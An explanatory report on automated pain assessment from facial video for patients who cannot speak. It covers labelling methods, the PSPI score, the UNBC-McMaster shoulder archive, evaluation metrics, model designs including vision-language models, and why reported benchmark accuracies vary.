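# Automated pain assessment from facial video: datasets, benchmarks and reliability for patients who cannot speak

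## How pain is judged when a patient cannot report it

Automated pain assessment from facial video uses software to estimate, from a recording of someone's face, whether that person is in pain and how badly. It is intended above all for people who cannot describe their pain, such as newborns, people with advanced dementia and patients under sedation. Researchers usually film people with and without pain, label each recording with a pain value, and train a machine learning model to predict that value from the face. Prkachin and Hammal (2021), in *Automated Assessment of Pain*, place a 2006 study of still photographs of newborns among the earliest efforts. By 2021, companies were marketing the first products.

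Most of the difficulty in automated pain assessment is in labeling the recordings. No instrument measures pain, so someone has to judge how much pain a recording shows, and a model trained on biased judgments will learn the same bias. Hospital and nursing home staff had to make these judgments long before the software existed.

### The patient's own word

The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies tissue damage or resembles the experience that accompanies it, and most of the field uses this definition. Only the patient feels the pain directly, which is the reason for using self-report, the patient's own statement of pain. Self-report can be a number from 0 to 10, a word from a list, a mark on a line running from no pain to the worst pain (a visual analogue scale, or VAS) or, for children, a choice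 among drawn faces. It is still the primary method of assessment, according to the review *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment*, and clinical studies commonly use it as the reference standard against which they compare a new tool.

The IASP's 1979 definition of pain relied more on speech than the current one. It included pain "described in terms of such damage", and critics objected that this wording served newborns and others without language poorly. Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Revised IASP definition of pain* why their task force removed the phrase. The task force kept a note asking for respect for a person's own report and added that inability to communicate does not rule out pain.

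A patient's pain rating is less exact than it looks. Prkachin and Hammal (2021) discuss this problem in their survey *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior*. A patient whose back pain rating falls from 8 to 4 after rehabilitation does not necessarily have half the pain. In one experiment using painful cold, people who had marked the most painful end of a line scale often chose a considerably milder grade on a verbal questionnaire at the end of the session. Volunteers in another experiment rated electric shocks as more or less painful depending on whether they had just seen someone else bear them well. Men routinely report less pain than women, and it is hard to tell whether they feel less or have learned to admit less.

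An imprecise report of pain is better than none, but some patients cannot give one. Infants cannot yet speak. Some people with dementia can talk but cannot report their pain reliably, and intensive-care patients with a breathing tube cannot speak even though they may be fully awake. The American Society for Pain Management Nursing's recommendations, *Pain Assessment in the Patient Unable to Self-Report* (2019), cover five such populations, including newborns, toddlers and young children, and people with intellectual disabilities.

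### What carers score instead

In the society's later recommendations, *Pain Assessment in the Patient Unable to Self-Report*, Herr, Anderson and colleagues (2024) start from the position that no valid and reliable objective measure of pain exists. Heart rate and sweating change with pain, but they also change with fear. Herr and colleagues therefore ask nurses to work through a hierarchy of assessment practices, gathering whatever information lets them infer pain and then watching how the patient responds to treatment.

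When a patient cannot report pain, much of the information about it comes from an observational scale, a checklist on which a carer scores visible and audible signs. Examples include the Abbey Pain Scale and PAINAD (Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia), which Victoria Warden, Ann Hurley and Ladislav Volicer developed for people in late-stage dementia. PAINAD has five items, each scored 0, 1 or 2.

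| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing | Normal | Laboured at times, or a short spell of fast breathing | Noisy and laboured, a long spell of fast breathing, or a cycle of deepening, fading and stopping |
| Voice | No sounds of distress | An occasional moan, or quiet complaining speech | Repeated calling out, loud moaning, crying |
| Face | Smiling or blank | Sad, frightened or frowning | Grimacing |
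| Body | Relaxed | Tense, pacing or fidgeting | Rigid, fists clenched, knees drawn up, pushing away or hitting out |
| Consolability | Needs no comforting | A voice or a touch distracts or calms | Nothing distracts or calms |

For example, a resident who breathes normally (0), moans now and then (1), grimaces (2), fidgets (1) and settles when a nurse holds her hand (1) scores 5 out of 10. One common reading treats 1 to 3 as mild pain, 4 to 6 as moderate and 7 to 10 as severe, so her pain would count as moderate.

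Translating a behavioural score into a pain intensity is contentious. Ascension's hospital guidance, *Principles of Highly Reliable Care* (2016), warns staff against it because a low score does not mean mild pain. On that view, a carer may take a rise from 3 yesterday to 5 today on the same scale as a hint that the resident's pain has grown, but may not equate that 5 with a 5 that another patient has reported aloud. Totals from different scales are not comparable either. A nursing textbook from BCcampus describes PACSLAC, which has 60 items that the carer marks present or absent, and DOLOPLUS-2, which runs from 0 to 30 and on which 5 or more indicates pain. In intensive care, staff at the Canadian hospital LHSC use the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool, which has four items and a maximum score of 8.

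Observers also tend to underestimate pain, and Prkachin and Hammal refer to a substantial literature on this. *Painful Data* (Lucey, Cohn and colleagues, 2011) describes an archive of 200 videos of people with shoulder pain moving their arms. After each movement the patient marked the worst pain on a 0 to 10 line, and a trained observer later rated the recording from 0 to 5. Zero meant no pain on both scales. Observers gave a zero to 92 videos and patients to 35, so in at least 57 videos a patient reported pain that a trained observer did not see.

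Some of that pain was slight, since 42 videos have a self-report of 1. But even if observers rated all of those 0, along with all 35 videos that patients rated 0, that would account for only 77 of the 92. In at least 15 videos, then, the patient rated the pain 2 or higher and the observer rated it 0. Observer error may not explain every case, because some people's faces show nothing while they are in pain. But observers are also biased, and Prkachin and Hammal cite ample evidence that the sufferer's skin colour changes how much pain others see.

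### Coding the face

Researchers who wanted more detail than a score of 2 points for grimacing turned to the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), a manual published by the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen in 1978. Coders use it to describe any facial movement by the muscle actions that make it up, without interpreting what the movement means. Each movement is a numbered action unit (AU). For example, AU4 lowers the brows, and AU12 pulls up the corners of the lips, as in a smile. For most units, the coder also records strength on a five-step scale from A (a trace) to E (the maximum), which analysts convert to 1 to 5, with 0 for an absent action.

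This separation made it possible to ask which movements actually go with pain. Miriam Kunz and colleagues pooled 37 studies in a 2019 systematic review, which Prkachin and Hammal summarise. A small set of actions reliably separated pain from its absence, in experiments and in clinics alike:

- brow lowering (AU4)
- tightening around the eyes (AU6 or AU7)
- nose wrinkling or raising of the upper lip (AU9 or AU10)
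- opening of the mouth (AU25, AU26 or AU27)

In studies of clinical pain, the facial actions associated with pain included closing the eyes (AU43). The same actions appeared in participants with and without cognitive impairments, which is important for assessing pain in people with dementia. Coders find closely similar actions in newborns' faces.

Kenneth Prkachin and Patricia Solomon had by then turned most of this list into a single number. In *The structure, reliability and validity of pain expression* (2008) they coded the faces of 129 people with shoulder pain during arm movements, and found that brow lowering, tightening around the eyes, the nose-and-lip action and eye closure behaved like one combined expression. An index built from those four gave similar results on a second occasion and tracked the patients' own ratings. Researchers know it as the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Intensity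 score, or PSPI, and calculate it for one video frame at a time:

PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

Here "max" means that only the stronger of the two actions counts. The pairs share muscles, as *Facial representations of complex affective states combining pain and a negative emotion* explains: AU6 and AU7 both help to close the ring around the eye, while AU9 and AU10 are different stages of contraction in the muscle that lifts the upper lip. Adding both members of a pair would count much the same effort twice. A worked frame:

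| Part of the formula | What the face does | Possible range | Codes in this frame | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU4 | Brows lower | 0–5 | AU4 = 2 | 2 |
| max(AU6, AU7) | Cheeks rise; eyelids tighten | 0–5 | AU6 = 3, AU7 = 4 | 4 |
| max(AU9, AU10) | Nose wrinkles; upper lip rises | 0–5 | AU9 = 0, AU10 = 1 | 1 |
| AU43 | Eyes close | 0 or 1 | AU43 = 1 | 1 |
| PSPI | | 0–16 | | 8 |

The score is popular partly because it is simple to compute and gives a model a target for every frame. But it measures facial expression, which corresponds only loosely to pain. The formula omits mouth opening, which is on the 37-study list, and anyone who rests with closed eyes scores 1. In *Pain and Disgust*, Kunz, Peter and colleagues (2013) applied heat to sixty people and showed them disgusting pictures. They recorded nearly the same individual actions in both conditions, but the actions differed in strength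 and in how they combined. Summing the actions discards most of the information about combinations. People in pain also differ in how they combine the actions. Among 126 shoulder-pain patients, analysts found four distinct patterns with only narrowed eyes in common. For some patients, the face is a poor guide to pain. *Using AI to Detect Pain through Facial Expressions* gives the example of Parkinson's disease, a movement disorder that can keep the scored actions from appearing however bad the pain is.

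Learning FACS takes about 100 hours, and coding takes roughly 100 times as long as the video lasts, because coders have to replay each stretch in slow motion and stop on single frames. A minute of video takes an hour and forty minutes to code, which is too slow for any ward. Prkachin and Hammal blame this burden for how little clinics and pain researchers have used facial coding. It is also the main reason people began trying to automate the work.

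### What the label on a recording stands for

The pain label on a recording can come from the experimenter, an observer or the person in the video. The experimenter can base it on the strength of the stimulus, such as the temperature of a heated plate on the arm, or on whether the sore or the healthy shoulder was moved. An observer can code the face into a PSPI value or score the whole recording from an overall impression. The person in the video can report their own pain.

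A simpler form of observer rating needs no FACS training. Untrained raters watch the recordings and say how much pain they see, and researchers add raters until the average rating is reliable. Prkachin and Hammal call this a judgment study and are somewhat surprised that the field has not used it more.

PSPI gives a value for every frame of a video, while a self-report or an overall impression gives one value for the whole video. The same footage therefore yields far more PSPI labels. Models need many examples, which gives developers a reason to use PSPI despite its faults.

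Lucey and colleagues print four example videos with all the ratings side by side. The PSPI value belongs to the most expressive frame.

| Video | Self-report (0–10) | Observer (0–5) | PSPI at the peak (0–16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| b | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| c | 7 | 3 | 15 |
| d | 6 | 2 | 6 |

Three of the four faces have the same PSPI, but the patients reported pain of 9, 6 and 6, and the observer scored them 5, 4 and 2. The observer gave the most contorted of the four a middling 3. (The printed PSPI for video c is 14, but the action units listed for it add up to 15.) These examples are hand-picked. Over the whole set, the observer's score and the self-report had a correlation of 0.74, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Two observers rating the same videos correlated at 0.80, so the patient and the observer agreed nearly as well as two observers did.

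Measures of pain can disagree systematically as well as randomly. *Sex differences in facial expressions of pain* pooled experimental data and found that women had lower pain thresholds and so received less heat than men, rated their pain the same, and showed more of it on their faces. Labels based on temperature would therefore put the women in less pain than the men, labels based on self-report would put them in equal pain, and labels based on facial coding would put the women in more, even though each label is accurate for what it measures. Brain imaging suggests one possible reason for the mismatch. Picard and colleagues trained a model to predict volunteers' facial expressions from brain scans taken during painful heat. The activity behind the expressions was largely distinct from the activity behind spoken ratings, according to Neuroscience News' *Facial Expressions of Pain Are Linked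 to Distinct Brain Activity*.

The choice of label determines what a model learns. Lucey and colleagues used the observer's rating for their experiments on whole videos, with the stated aim of having the system mimic a human observer. At least 57 videos in which the patient reported pain and the observer saw none therefore count as painless, and a model that reproduced the labels perfectly would miss the pain in all of them. For patients who cannot speak, the patient's own report is not available as a label, so developers must either have someone else supply it or train on people who can talk and trust that both groups show pain in their faces in the same way.

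### How researchers score a model

Researchers test a model by comparing its output with the labels on recordings it has not seen, whatever kind of label they use. Suppose there are 100 test clips, 20 labelled "pain" and 80 labelled "no pain". The model flags 24 clips as pain, of which 16 are labelled "pain" and 8 are labelled "no pain".

- **Accuracy** is the share of all clips it gets right. It caught 16 pain clips and correctly passed over 72 others, so accuracy is 88%.
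- **Sensitivity** is the share of pain clips it catches: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of painless clips it leaves alone: 72 of 80, or 90%.

Accuracy alone can be misleading. A program that labelled every frame "no pain" would be 80% accurate here, with a sensitivity of zero. The imbalance in the example is typical, because most frames in most pain recordings show no pain. For the same reason, sensitivity and specificity need to be read together. Prkachin and Hammal describe an early system for shoulder-pain video that detected 82% of the pain frames and wrongly flagged 30% of the others, a specificity of 70%. In 100 frames, 20 of them showing pain, that means about 16 correct alarms and 24 false ones.

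Most models give each clip a number, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the number counts as pain. A lower cut-off catches more pain but raises more false alarms. The **AUC** (area under the curve) does not depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that the model scores a random pain example above a random no-pain example, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two pain clips score 0.9 and 0.4, and two painless clips score 0.6 and 0.2. The pain clip scores higher in three of the four possible pairings (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 0.75. A good AUC shows that a model ranks clips well, but not whether any particular cut-off would work on a ward.

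For scores on a scale, studies often use the **ICC** (intraclass correlation coefficient), which measures how closely repeated or paired ratings agree. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. If two nurses both give three patients 2, 5 and 8, the ICC is 1. If the second nurse instead gives 4, 7 and 10, an ordinary correlation is still 1 because the two sets of scores rise together, but the version of the ICC that measures exact agreement drops to 0.82. In judgment studies, the usual target for the averaged ratings is at least 0.80.

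These figures mean little unless we know whether the model trained on the people it was tested on. In a **subject-independent test**, a model is tested only on people whose recordings it did not train on. Suppose a dataset has twenty clips from each of ten patients. If a researcher holds back 40 of the 200 clips at random, the model will almost certainly have trained on other clips of the same people, and could do well partly by recognising them. Holding back all the clips of two patients prevents this. Some methods cannot be tested this way. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues built a system that estimates a person's self-reported pain from video, but it first had to learn from that person's earlier ratings, which someone who has never been able to rate their pain cannot provide.

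## The shoulder-pain archive and how a model is trained on it

The 200 shoulder videos whose ratings so often disagreed belong to the UNBC-McMaster Shoulder Pain Expression Archive. It is named after the Canadian universities behind it, the University of Northern British Columbia and McMaster University. Researchers have trained more pain models on it than on any other dataset. A 2019 review that Prkachin and Hammal cite found that about 41% of the literature on automatic pain assessment used it.

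### The patients and the filming

The recordings come from a study of 129 people with shoulder pain, 66 women and 63 men. Researchers recruited them at three physiotherapy clinics and through advertisements on the McMaster campus, and about a quarter were students. Their diagnoses included arthritis, tendonitis and dislocation, and over half were taking medication for the pain.

Each person did eight movement tests, four per arm, which involved raising the arm and rotating it inwards and outwards. They first stood and moved the arm themselves as far as it would go. Then they lay on a bed with a pillow under the head while a physiotherapist moved the arm, stopping at the limit of its range or when the patient asked. Tests of the healthy arm served as a comparison because they showed the same face during the same movements, with less pain.

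In 2011 Lucey and colleagues released part of this material to other researchers, comprising 200 videos of 25 people and 48,398 frames. Every video comes from the standing tests, where the camera faced the patient, and in nearly 90% of the frames the head is within 10 degrees of straight ahead. The release left out the tests done lying down, which were filmed from below, about 70 degrees off centre. That footage would have been harder to analyse, but it is closer to the view a camera would have of someone in a hospital bed.

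The 25 patients are 13 women and 12 men, according to Werner, Al-Hamadi and colleagues (2018), who sorted the videos by arm in *Head movements and postures as pain behavior*. The 109 videos of the sore arm last 12 seconds on average, and the 91 of the healthy arm last 7 seconds. Patients rated their pain 4.8 out of 10 on average for the sore arm and 1.4 for the healthy one, so the healthy-arm videos are not necessarily painless.

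Researchers can apply to use the recordings for scientific work on how people perceive or assess pain, the only use the patients consented to. The terms forbid using the recordings commercially or passing them on.

### Labels for frames and labels for videos

Three certified FACS coders scored 11 facial actions in each frame, and a fourth reviewed all of their work. The 11 include all the actions used to calculate PSPI, plus mouth movements that PSPI leaves out. To check consistency, coders independently scored 1,738 frames from 20 of the participants a second time. They agreed 95% of the time, using a formula that does not correct for chance agreement.

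Each video also has four labels. Two are the patient's mark on the 0 to 10 line and the trained observer's score. For the other two, the patient picked words from 15-step lists, one for how strong the pain was ("extremely weak" to "extremely intense") and one for how hard it was to bear ("bearable" to "excruciating").

A developer therefore has 48,398 PSPI values to learn from but only 200 self-reports. However, the 48,398 frames hold far fewer separate examples of a face, because a video averages 242 frames and neighbouring frames are almost the same picture.

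### From a video frame to a pain score

The system that Lucey and colleagues published with the archive shows the steps plainly, and most later systems follow them in some form.

1. **Find the face and its landmarks.** The program fits a mesh of 66 points to the eyes, brows, nose, mouth and jaw. The mesh is an average face shape plus a weighted sum of typical deformations, written s = s₀ + p₁s₁ + … + pₘsₘ. One deformation might open the mouth and another might shut the eyes. The program adjusts the weights p until the mesh matches the picture.
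2. **Align.** It shifts, rotates and rescales the mesh to a standard position, so that a tilted head or a step towards the camera does not look like a change of expression.
3. **Extract features.** Features are the numbers that the model will actually see. The shape features are the aligned coordinates, 66 points times two, or 132 numbers. For the appearance features, the program warps the face onto the average shape, triangle by triangle, and keeps a grey image of 87 by 93 pixels. Since every face now has the same outline, what remains is mostly texture, such as wrinkles and lowered lids.
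4. **Predict.** A classifier turns the features into a score, and a cut-off turns the score into "pain" or "no pain".

The automatic landmarks are very accurate. On 2,584 hand-marked images, nearly all of them fell within 2 pixels of the manual ones, with faces scaled to put 50 pixels between the eyes. But this accuracy depended on people marking key frames by hand in every video before the program filled in the rest, and a new patient's video would have needed the same marking.

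The classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that separates two groups of examples with the widest possible gap. With a linear SVM the score is just a weighted sum. Suppose there were only two features, the distance from brow to eye and the opening of the eye, both in pixels, and training had produced the rule

score = 10 − 0.5 × brow distance − 0.5 × eye opening.

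A relaxed face with a brow distance of 14 and an eye opening of 10 scores −2, which counts as no pain. A pinched face with 10 and 4 scores 3, which counts as pain. The real system does the same with thousands of features, and training consists of finding the weights. Lucey and colleagues trained on 24 people and tested on the one left out, 25 times over, and treated any frame with a PSPI of 1 or more as pain. The AUC was 0.77 with shape features, 0.81 with appearance features and 0.84 with both. (The review *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* lists the middle figure as 80.9% accuracy, which is a different measure.)

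Ahmed Ashraf and colleagues had tried similar features and SVMs slightly earlier, on shoulder-pain footage from the same study. They compared training on frame labels with training on whole-video labels. The model trained on frame labels caught 82% of pain frames and wrongly flagged 30% of the others, while the model trained on whole-video labels caught 77% and wrongly flagged 44%. A likely reason for the gap is that a video labelled "pain" contains many frames in which the face is at rest. A different cut-off cannot explain it, because the second model did worse on both measures.

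### Adding up action units or predicting pain directly

PSPI is a sum of action units, so a developer can train one detector per unit and add up the results, or train a model directly on the pain score.

Prkachin and Hammal describe an early comparison by the same group in which a direct classifier reached an AUC of 0.75. Classifiers that first detected action units and then inferred pain from them reached 0.77 or 0.78, depending on which units they used. With 25 patients, that difference is weak evidence that detecting action units first works better. The later rise to 0.84 came from combining shape and appearance features in a direct classifier.

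Detecting action units first and calculating the pain score from them has practical advantages. A nurse can see that the program found lowered brows and a wrinkled nose, and can disagree with it. Researchers can train the detectors on facial images unrelated to pain, which are much more plentiful. They can also keep the same detectors if they replace PSPI with a better formula.

But errors in the detectors carry over into the total. Lucey and colleagues' detector for raising the upper lip was good, with an AUC of 0.89. Their detector for brow lowering, which is a whole term of PSPI, had an AUC of 0.57 on the combined features, barely above chance, and 0.73 on shape alone. The formula also turns random error into bias wherever it takes the larger of two values. Suppose AU6 and AU7 both have a true strength of 2, and each detector is equally likely to read 1, 2 or 3, independently of the other.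 The larger of the two readings averages 2.44, so the program overstates the pain even though neither detector is biased. A direct model avoids this, but it can also use anything else in the picture that happens to correlate with pain in 25 people, whether or not it has to do with their faces.

The detectors have improved a great deal since. Bishay, Page and Mavadati (2025), in *PainNet*, predicted patients' own ratings from action units and compared sources of those units, keeping the rest of the model the same. The ICC between predicted and actual ratings was 0.49 with ten units from an older commercial detector and 0.67 with ten from its successor, which was trained and tested on about 55,000 videos of people from many countries. With the archive's hand-coded units it was 0.68, so for this purpose software now does about as well as the certified coders. Adding ten more units that nobody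 had hand-coded raised the ICC to 0.71.

### Using time

FACS coders tell a blink from a longer eye closure by how long the eyes stay closed, which a single frame does not show. A single frame also does not show whether a frown is new or is how the person always looks. Models that take several frames as input can use both kinds of information.

Early deep learning systems divided the work. A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes small filters over each image, and training sets the filters, so nobody has to design the features by hand. A recurrent network then reads the CNN's output frame by frame and carries a running summary forward. In one common type, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), each step is a weighted average:

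new summary = (1 − z) × old summary + z × candidate from this frame,

where the network computes z, a number between 0 and 1, from the data. If the summary is 0.8 after a grimace and the next frame suggests 0, a z of 0.1 leaves 0.72 and the grimace is still in memory. A z of 0.9 leaves 0.08 and it is nearly gone. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks use a more elaborate version of the same idea.

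Other designs treat time as a third dimension of the image. *Towards Intelligent Pain Monitoring Systems* (Naseer, Tayyib and Rashid, 2026) describes one by Huang and colleagues that ran three networks side by side. The first took in blocks of successive frames, the second single images, and the third landmark positions, and a final layer merged the three.

Video transformers, the more recent approach, compare every frame (or patch of a frame) with every other one instead of keeping a running summary. They weight each pair by how relevant one is to the other, then describe each frame by a weighted average of all of them. A wince at the start of a movement can then directly affect how the model interprets a frame ten seconds later, whereas a recurrent network would have to carry that information through every step in between. This takes more computation, since an average archive video of 242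 frames has 58,564 pairs of frames to compare. A transformer also usually needs more training examples than a CNN because it starts with few built-in assumptions about images.

Reported scores rose as models became more complex. *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management*, a 2026 scoping review, describes a 2020 model by Bargshady and colleagues combining a CNN with an LSTM that reads the sequence in both directions. It classified facial images by pain level with 90% test accuracy and an AUC of 0.984. Such scores depend heavily on whether the people in the test set were also in the training set, so the rise from 0.84 in 2011 doesn't show that the problem is nearly solved.

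### Learning from other faces first

Prkachin and Hammal report that work on detecting action units suggests performance stops improving once the training set has about 60 people. The archive has 25, so most developers start with a network already trained on other face data (pretraining) and then train it briefly on pain videos (fine-tuning).

Many pain models began from VGGFace, a CNN trained to recognise people in a large collection of photographs. Its filters already respond to eyes and lips, so the network only has to learn from the pain videos how to use those features. But training on face recognition also makes the network sensitive to differences between people and insensitive to passing expressions, whereas a pain model needs the reverse.

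Newer methods need no labels for the first stage of training. Masked autoencoding hides most of each image or video clip and trains a network to fill in the missing patches. To complete a face with the mouth hidden, the network has to learn how mouths relate to eyes and cheeks, and it can learn this from any face video. The researcher then discards the part of the network that reconstructs the image, keeps the part that encodes it, and trains a small classifier on top with the few labelled patients. *ReMiX-MAE* (2026) applies this kind of model to facial video recorded in clinics.

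*PainFormer* (2025) pretrained one network on 14 tasks at once with 10.9 million samples, then used a second, smaller transformer to estimate pain from the first network's output. In a comparison with 75 other methods, the model beat or matched the best results on two datasets of volunteers with induced pain, neither of which was the shoulder archive.

### Predicting the patient's own rating

PSPI depends only on the face, so a good enough model could in principle reproduce it exactly, whereas a self-report also depends on other things. Three of Lucey and colleagues' four example faces had the same peak PSPI but not all the same self-report, so a model given only that score would predict at least one of the three self-reports incorrectly.

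Daniel Lopez-Martinez and colleagues dealt with this in 2017 by adapting the model to each patient. A recurrent network first estimated PSPI for each frame, and a second model turned the sequence of estimates into a rating from 0 to 10. They also computed an expressiveness score for each patient, the observer's rating divided by the patient's own. A woman who rated her pain 8 when the observer rated it 2 scores 0.25, and a man who rated his pain 5 when the observer rated it 4 scores 0.8. A slight grimace from her should then count for much more than the same grimace from him. This calibration requires the patient's earlier ratings.

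DeepFaceLIFT, from Dianbo Liu and colleagues in the same year, replaced the earlier ratings with age, gender and complexion, which anyone can supply. One network estimated a rating for every frame, using the video's single rating as the label for each. A second model then produced a final rating from summary statistics of those estimates. The method can rate new patients, but it assumes that people of the same age, gender and complexion show pain alike, and with 25 patients there are very few of any one description to learn from.

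Diyala Erekat and colleagues (2020) trained a CNN and a recurrent network together to predict pain ratings directly from images. Because each patient had rated their pain on several scales, they also penalised the model for predicting incompatible ratings, such as a high mark on the visual analogue scale with a mild verbal rating. Benjamin Szczapa and colleagues instead tracked facial landmarks through the video, in two versions of their method. Xiaojing Xu and colleagues worked first from images and then from the archive's hand-coded action units.

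Bishay and colleagues collected the results of these systems, leaving out Lopez-Martinez's because he had tested it differently. The first row of the table was added for this report. It shows the error of a program that doesn't use the video and always answers 2, the median rating, calculated from Lucey and colleagues' count of the 200 ratings.

| System | What it sees | Mean error (0–10 scale) | ICC |
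|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering 2 | Nothing | 2.38 | – |
| Szczapa, first version | Landmark paths | 2.44 | – |
| Erekat | Face images | 2.34 | – |
| DeepFaceLIFT | Landmarks | 2.18 | 0.35 |
| Xu, first version | Face images | 1.95 | 0.43 |
| Xu, second version | Hand-coded action units, PSPI | 1.73 | 0.61 |
| Szczapa, second version | Landmark paths | 1.59 | – |
| PainNet | Detected action units | 1.53 | 0.71 |

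Two of the published systems did little or no better than the constant answer on mean error, and DeepFaceLIFT was better by a fifth of a point. A constant answer also can't distinguish one patient from another. The more recent systems do clearly better.

PainNet compares a new video with eleven reference videos from the training patients, one for each rating from 0 to 10, and estimates how well each matches. For every video, it takes the estimated probability that each of 20 action units is present in each frame, runs a GRU over half-second segments, and summarizes the results in four statistics, including the mean and a smoothed maximum. In testing, it repeats the comparison with five sets of reference videos and takes the median answer. Training penalizes confusing a 2 with a 9 more than confusing a 2 with a 3. Bishay and colleagues tested on five patients at a time, none of whom had been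 in training.

The program first subtracts each action unit's average over the video, so that someone whose brows are always low starts from zero. This small step may matter more than it looks, because it is a mild form of personal calibration that needs no ratings from the patient. It corrects for how a face looks at rest but not for how readily the person grimaces, and it would also remove signs of pain that stay constant throughout the recording.

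The ICC of 0.71 may overstate PainNet's accuracy, because Bishay and colleagues tried several versions of nearly every component and the final model is the best entry in each comparison. Changing how the model measures similarity between videos raised the ICC from 0.45 to 0.71, and with 200 videos, part of such a gain can be luck. The mean error is 1.84 when each of the eleven ratings counts equally, which means that the model does worse on the rarer ratings, most of them high. Still, the trained observer's scores correlated with the patients' ratings at 0.74. A correlation and an ICC are not strictly comparable, but PainNet may be getting close to the limit of what can be inferred from these faces.

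### General-purpose models

All the systems described so far were trained on data from people in pain. Vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words, can attempt the task from written instructions alone. They don't need a pain dataset, which is useful because the field is short of them.

The fullest test on patients so far involves children. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven vision large language framework for pediatric pain assessment*, took 286 still images from surveillance video of 104 children having blood drawn in a Guangzhou hospital. Five pain experts scored every image on FLACC, an observational scale for children that covers the face, legs, activity, crying and consolability. A score became the label if at least three experts agreed on it, and the experts settled the rest by discussion. The researchers then gave the images to OpenAI's GPT-4o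 and instructed it to work through the items one at a time, giving a reason before each score. They did not fine-tune GPT-4o, because they thought it unethical to do so with pictures of children's faces. For comparison, they fine-tuned Qwen2-VL, a model with downloadable weights.

GPT-4o matched the expert consensus 86.36% of the time and senior experts matched it 84.69% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Conventional models trained on the same material did worse than both. GPT-4o's result is impressive for a model with no training on the task, but the conditions helped. Technicians had picked images with a clear view of the child, and the text with each image stated whether the child was crying, which an annotator had determined from the sound. This in effect filled in one of the five items beforehand. The model could also see the arms and legs, so the study provides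 little evidence about faces alone. Li and colleagues did the analysis in late 2024, and later models may well do better.

The evidence on the shoulder archive itself is thinner. In *Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning*, El Othmani and Naouali (2026) report a mean error of 1.38 for models like CLIP, which learned to match internet pictures with their captions, without any pain training. They report about 0.7 for models trained on the archive's labels. If these are PSPI points per frame, neither figure is good, because about 83% of the frames have a PSPI of 0 and a program that always answered 0 would have a mean error of at most 0.55. Some of the comparison figures are also doubtful, since the table credits Lucey and colleagues' 2011 system with a mean error of 0.98, but the 2011 paper reports only AUCs. The archive's ban on passing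 recordings on may be one reason researchers have not sent the videos to a commercial chatbot.

Research on emotion suggests what such models look at. *Reading Smiles* (2025) tested several on photographs of faces and found that their performance shifted depending on whether the teeth were visible. GPT-4o, the best of them, relied heavily on eyebrow position. Lowered brows are part of the pain expression, but also of anger and squinting, and open mouths show teeth in laughter as well as in pain. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports stronger results on fine-grained facial emotion. The models fall below the level of agreement among experts when judged by their written answers alone, but rise above it when researchers look beyond those answers.

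## Why reported accuracy on the shoulder archive varies so widely

Results on the shoulder archive are hard to compare, even though dozens of research groups have tested models on the same 200 videos of 25 people. *Application of AI in Multilevel Pain Assessment Using Facial Images* (Huo et al., 2024) reviews 45 studies that grade pain from faces, and the 33 that used the archive reported accuracies from 75% to 99%. Some of this range reflects better and worse models, but much of it comes from choices about how to run the test, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

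### The score for never finding pain

Most frames in the archive show no pain. In *Siamese and triplet network-based pain expression in robotic avatars*, Lee, Lee and Kim (2024) count 40,149 of the 48,398 frames at PSPI 0. A program that always answered "no pain" would therefore be right on 83.0% of frames, with a sensitivity of zero.

The original paper by Lucey and colleagues gives a slightly different count. Its table lists 40,029 such frames, or 82.7%, though its text says 83.6%. The table is probably right, because its rows add up to the full total and its counts match a later score-by-score tally in *Automated detection of pain levels using deep feature extraction* (Barua, Baygin and colleagues, 2022). Either way, a model that labelled every frame as pain-free would be about 83% accurate on the whole archive.

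Some published results are close to that level. Barua and colleagues list a vision transformer by El Morabit and Rivenq at 84.15% on all 48,398 frames, and *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* lists pain detection by Rodriguez and colleagues at 83.1%. These models may still have learned to detect pain. A model that detects 80% of the pain frames and wrongly flags 16% of the others also has an accuracy of about 83%, and it is far more useful than one that never flags pain. Lucey and colleagues reported the AUC because accuracy doesn't distinguish the two.

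Average error has the same weakness. Going by the score-by-score tally, a program that always answered 0 would be off by only 0.45 points on average, and Huang and colleagues' 2022 model is only slightly better, with a mean error of 0.40. But the model's mean squared error is 0.76, against 1.9 for the constant answer. Squaring makes a missed 12 count 144 times as much as a missed 1, so the model must be doing better than the constant answer on the rare frames with strong expressions.

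### The same moment in training and test

Neighbouring frames in the archive's videos are only about a twenty-fifth of a second apart. In ten-fold cross-validation, a researcher splits the data into ten equal groups, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, then repeats this until every group has been tested. If the researcher shuffles individual frames before splitting them, about 99% of test frames have at least one neighbour in the training data. The model has then already seen the same face a moment earlier or later, usually with the same PSPI. This is known as data leakage, because information from the test recordings has reached the model in training.

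Barua and colleagues' system shows how far this can carry a score. They divided the frames randomly into ten folds and reported 95.57% accuracy on four pain levels. The system works as follows:

1. It cuts each face into 21 horizontal strips.
2. A network trained on photographs of objects, with no further training on faces, turns the strips and the whole face into 22,000 numbers.
3. A selection step keeps the 768 most useful numbers.
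4. Each test frame gets the label of the single most similar training frame.

After a random split, the training frame most similar to a test frame will usually show the same patient a fraction of a second earlier or later. The method can then score well by matching neighbouring frames, without having learned what pain looks like on other people's faces. Three alternative networks all scored within 0.55 points of the best one, which fits this explanation. The selection step probably leaks information too, because it chose the 768 features by their performance in ten-fold tests on the same frames.

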